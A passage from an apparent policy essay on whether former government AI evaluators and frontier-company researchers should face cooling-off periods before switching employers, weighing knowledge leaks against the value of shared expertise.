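This is a good reason to keep someone with fresh secrets away from a rival, but a weaker reason to keep her away for a full year, because much of what she knows about unreleased models becomes public within months. Frontier companies also accept this risk from their own researchers, although they chose to hire those researchers and had no such choice over the government's evaluators.

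### The case for easier movement

The opposing argument is that companies need people who understand public testing and governments need people who know the companies. A former evaluator at Company A can identify which of its safeguards would fail under a serious attack and help repair them. She can also make the company's internal tests more like the government's, so that officials can compare the results. A researcher who moves from a frontier company to government knows where a developer is likely to look for problems and where it isn't. She may recognise that a model scored poorly because it was badly configured, when an evaluator without that experience would conclude that the model was harmless.

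Doverty wanted the British rules to recognise the benefit of sharing public-service experience with industry. In a 1961 message that the Office of Legal Counsel quotes in its Tech Force opinion, President Kennedy said that government, too, needed people with a wide range of experience. He warned that ethics laws could create "wholly unnecessary obstacles" to recruiting them.

This argument is especially strong in AI because the frontier companies employ so many of the people who can do the work. Under a year-long ban on joining any of them, a 28-year-old researcher would have to leave her field for a year after leaving government. Many of the researchers with the best offers would probably refuse a government job on those terms. The few who accepted might be people who never wanted to work in industry, and a testing body made up entirely of them would know less about how the companies operate.

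However, a short delay would preserve most of the benefits of movement. If an evaluator joins Company A three months after leaving the government, her understanding of safeguards will be nearly as useful there, but her knowledge of Company B's next model may be worth very little. Advocates of easier movement have a stronger objection to long, unpaid or unpredictable waits than to a short one that the government pays for and announces before hiring her.
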